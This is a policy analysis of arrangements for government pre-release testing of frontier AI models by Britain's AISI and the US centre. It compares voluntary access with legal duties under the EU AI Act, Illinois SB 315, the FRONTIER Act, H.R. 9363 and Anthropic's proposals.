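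The most useful term in an agreement with Washington would set the order of testing and limit how long American officials could test a model before AISI gets access. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before release. If AISI has to wait until American officials have finished, and they take 25 days, it gets five. If the agreement gives the Americans a ten-day head start, AISI gets 20 days even if they are still working. The White House would still get access first, in keeping with the Bletchley text of 2023, which gave governments a particular responsibility for models developed in their own countries. American officials would probably want the right to extend the head start if they found something alarming. Britain could accept one extension of a few days if a named official had to request it.

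Joint testing, which the two institutes did with two unreleased models in 2024, would go further. American officials would see everything AISI saw as it happened, which should ease their worry about foreign testers finding weaknesses first. The developer would also have to set up only one test. But AISI might have to accept American limits on publication, and the US centre currently publishes very little. Moving British testers to an American site would not by itself satisfy export controls, because the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The agreement would need a standing exemption for named AISI staff, much like the one Lutnick gave to Anthropic's partners.

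The agreement with the developer should include a duty to give reasons, which is the least burdensome term. A company that withheld a model would have two business days to tell AISI whether it was acting on its own decision, a government's request or a legal order, and when it expected access to begin. It would not have to reveal classified details. In early September, neither Anthropic nor the British government would say whether AISI might receive Mythos 5.1 later. Ministers would have known from a one-line answer whether to take the matter up with the company or with Washington.

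Companies may hesitate to disclose what the White House has asked of them, so the agreement between governments should expressly permit disclosure. RUSI argues that a government can more easily pressure developers who negotiate access one by one, and that a published common standard would give them a stronger basis for resisting. It concedes that standards take time to write and suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure. A rule requiring companies to say who asked them to withhold a model would be short enough to adopt before the next launch.

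## Whether to make access a legal duty

Under a duty to give reasons, a developer would have to tell AISI why it had withheld a model, but it could go on withholding it. Only legislation can make a refusal unlawful. A legislature could require only that developers hand over models for testing, or it could also let an agency block a release if the results were bad. Many objections to compulsion apply only to the power to block.

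### The case for voluntary access

A company that has to comply with a law tends to supply only what the law lists, after its lawyers have checked every item. A willing company can go further, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it let AISI read the written reasoning of the models that monitor its users. A legislator drafting a list a year earlier would hardly have thought to include that reasoning. If AISI had been a regulator, OpenAI's lawyers might also have asked whether each safeguard the testers broke counted as a breach of the law.

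Testers and developers can also change their terms much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) follows a 269-page draft AI law that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. They split it into separate bills for the committees responsible for each subject. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, while Anthropic and OpenAI had released several frontier models. Legislators would also have to define what they want tested. eWeek points out that this could be the model alone, or an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

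The British government has defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A legal duty would have made little difference to AISI's access to those models. Less than eight weeks later, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first.

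Some people who want stronger rules also distrust the officials who would apply them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes this point in a discussion reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock thinks it might make sense to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. The export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June makes this worry easy to understand. The worry is a good argument against letting one official block a release, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to give the government access for testing.

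### The case for a duty

As The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out, a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully decline testing and release the model. The US centre could not subpoena information about it. Fear of legislation might persuade companies to cooperate, but that threat is weak under an administration that prefers light regulation. The White House can put pressure on a company in other ways, as it did in June, but that pressure depends on politics and may have nothing to do with testing.

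A company can even profit by refusing access. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models on the same day. One gives testers 20 business days and the other launches at once, so the company that cooperates reaches its customers four weeks later. A legal duty on both would remove the refusing company's head start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in November 2026, writing that even if most companies behaved safely, the "defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

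A developer can also punish critical testers by withholding its next model. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this, even in the case of Mythos 5.1. But testers who fear losing access have a reason to soften their criticism, and a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

Voluntary access also makes refusals easy to hide. In January 2026 Narayan would not tell an MP whether four other developers had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave AISI to Gemini 3. A statute could require the testing body to report each refusal to Parliament, although ministers could adopt that rule now without legislation.

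### What existing law provides

The EU's AI Act already makes access a legal duty. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if documents are not enough to settle the question. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but it must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

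As adopted in 2024, the Act imposed duties on these developers from 2 August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

The Commission probably could not use Article 92 of the EU AI Act to get four weeks with a model before its release. The Act covers developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission can demand access once Europeans can use the model. A major update would be a harder case, because the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market, while the developer could argue that it was a new model. Developers that sign the Code of Practice accept outside evaluation before release in many cases, but they choose the evaluators.

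Illinois has chosen private audits. Charnock and colleagues quote the two relevant duties in the state law SB 315. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law. The auditor need not test an unreleased model, and the audit could take place months after a launch. A developer could refuse to give the US centre a model without breaking this law.

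### The live proposals

Britain's position has softened. On 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, was asked about mandatory pre-release testing. She promised that the government would bring forward AI legislation but did not say that it would require testing. Exactly a year later, Narayan told Parliament only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. A month later the government had still not announced any mandatory testing, so it had not settled who would receive a model, how early, or what the penalty for refusing would be.

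A bill to give the US centre a legal basis would keep access voluntary. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the centre to set up a process for signing voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations. It gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power, so a developer could refuse without penalty. The bill would still help with continuity. The commerce secretary would have three months to appoint a director, and the centre could exchange staff and information with allied institutes. But the section would expire after five years. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

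The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would create legal duties but give access mainly to private organisations. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuseonx, describes the bill's tiers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's framework was adequate, including for models used only internally.

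The June draft had included fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act also includes emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risks. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps earlier. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, is pressing for mandatory review by a government agency instead, arguing that private audits alone are not enough.

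In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The catastrophe would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other official could suspend a model, which would probably make a repeat of the June shutdown harder.

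Critics objected most to that threshold and to the draft's override of state laws. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that the department would also have to show why no alternative would prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Bullock thought the draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act. But Bullock found the draft's lack of licensing hard to defend, because auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit.

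Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) called for something much stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block both its release and its use inside the company. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, adds that Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules, whereas the October draft would have overridden some of them. The outline is not a bill and sets no testing window or fine.

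| Law or proposal | Who gets access | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | After the model reaches the EU market | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | A private auditor that the developer hires | Once a year | A breach of the audit duty, but no duty to government testers |
| British government's position | AISI, by consent | Before release, as now | No penalty, though a minister has not ruled out legislation |
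| H.R. 9363 | The US centre, by consent | As each agreement provides | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Continuously | A breach of federal law |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered private evaluators | Periodically | A breach of federal law, though only a judge could suspend a model |
| Amodei's November outline | Government agencies or licensed private testers | Before release | The government could block the release |

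Of the laws and proposals in the table, only Amodei's outline would require developers to let government-approved testers examine a model before release, and those testers might be private companies. A legislator who wants AISI or the US centre to have a right of access would have to name that body in the law.

Legislation would be hard to pass in the United States. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and supporters might have to weaken the rules considerably to get them.

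### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

Charnock and colleagues describe developers' fears that evaluators inside a company will uncover improprieties that damage its reputation or expose it to legal action. H.R. 9363 seems to respond to this concern. The bill would bar the centre from publishing what a developer told it without the developer's consent, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the activity it relates to.

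This is evidence of what people expect, but nobody has measured whether developers tell testers less when the testers have legal powers. Compulsory inspection is workable in other industries, since nuclear plants, banks and meat producers all have to admit inspectors, who can also look for things that nobody volunteered. Voluntary access does not guarantee candour either, since OpenAI can withhold information from the assessors it has invited in.

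A legal duty would probably raise the minimum that every developer provides but reduce what the most helpful developers offer beyond it. A legislature could limit that loss by barring officials from fining a company over anything it disclosed beyond the required list. The protection in H.R. 9363 goes too far for this purpose, because if a developer told the centre about a serious flaw and then ignored it, a regulator could not use the disclosure to make the company fix it.

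### Do governments have enough testers?

Britain is better placed than the United States, whose centre has far less money. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that the centre had fewer than 200 staff of all kinds. H.R. 9363 would let it hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person cap and raising the centre's budget, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

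The testing body's capacity matters more if the law forbids a launch until testing is complete. If the body is too busy, the launch is then delayed, whereas under a voluntary agreement the model launches untested. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. A body that tested one model at a time and took 20 business days for each would have started on the last one eight weeks late.

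Licensed private verifiers would add capacity, but they would recruit from the same small pool of experts. The newsletter amuseonx warns that if only a few firms qualify, the queue could effectively ban new competitors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated this and would have government auditors examine the verifier market every year. The staffing problem is a strong argument for starting with a narrow duty covering perhaps a dozen models a year, and for paying testers enough to stay.

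### Can a country compel a foreign developer?

Britain could forbid a company to sell a model to British customers until AISI had tested it. But it could not easily compel an American company to hand over a model held in California and not yet on sale in Britain. The company could launch in America first, and criminals abroad could then use the model against British hospitals while British customers were still waiting for it. A British duty would have more force against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

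ENISA waited three months for access to Mythos 5, despite the EU's much larger market. But ENISA was not using the Commission's power under Article 92, so the delay is weak evidence of how well that power will work.

American rules could also forbid the access that a foreign law required. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the White House's unpublished testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that received contradictory orders from the British and American governments would probably obey the American one, which has already shown that it can take a model off the market within days.

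The United States could most easily enforce a duty to give access before release, because most frontier developers outside China are American. It also has far more influence than Britain over the supply of advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips needed to train frontier models. Countries without an approved regime could not import these chips. The plan assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms could weaken the plan.

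Even an American law would not reach Chinese developers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that Amodei's rules would bind only American companies while Chinese ones publish new model weights nearly every month. Amodei's reply is to combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. These controls might slow Chinese developers, but they would not give anyone access to their models before release.

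### Which delays a statute would remove

A statute would mostly save the time people spend deciding whether to cooperate. Nobody at the developer would have to argue for each test, and executives could not leave a request for a reduced-safeguard model unanswered if the law required developers to provide one. Lawyers would also have less to negotiate if the law included the confidentiality rules.

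In the hypothetical case where both contacts leave on day 0, the testers lose 23 of their 30 days under a bare memorandum. A well-drafted statute might save ten of those days, five spent on the confidentiality terms and five on getting the reduced-safeguard model approved again. Both sides would still have to find successors, set up credentials and agree on the tests, so 17 days would remain for testing. The continuity terms leave 25 days for testing without any legislation.

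A legal duty to provide access would not shorten security screening or help a team that lacks the skill to test the model. It would also create new delays, since a company could dispute whether its model was covered or ask a court to suspend the request.

A legal duty would help most when a developer wants to launch before testing is complete. In the case where the reduced-safeguard model kept crashing, the developer released on schedule and the testers got only 12 of their promised 20 days. A law could impose a daily fine for launching before the testers had received all 20 days of working access, which would give the developer a strong reason to fix the crashes quickly. The count should start once access works, even if the testers are not ready, so that the developer is not fined for the government's delays. A government with too few testers would then lose some of its testing time, and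 the developer could launch before testing was finished.
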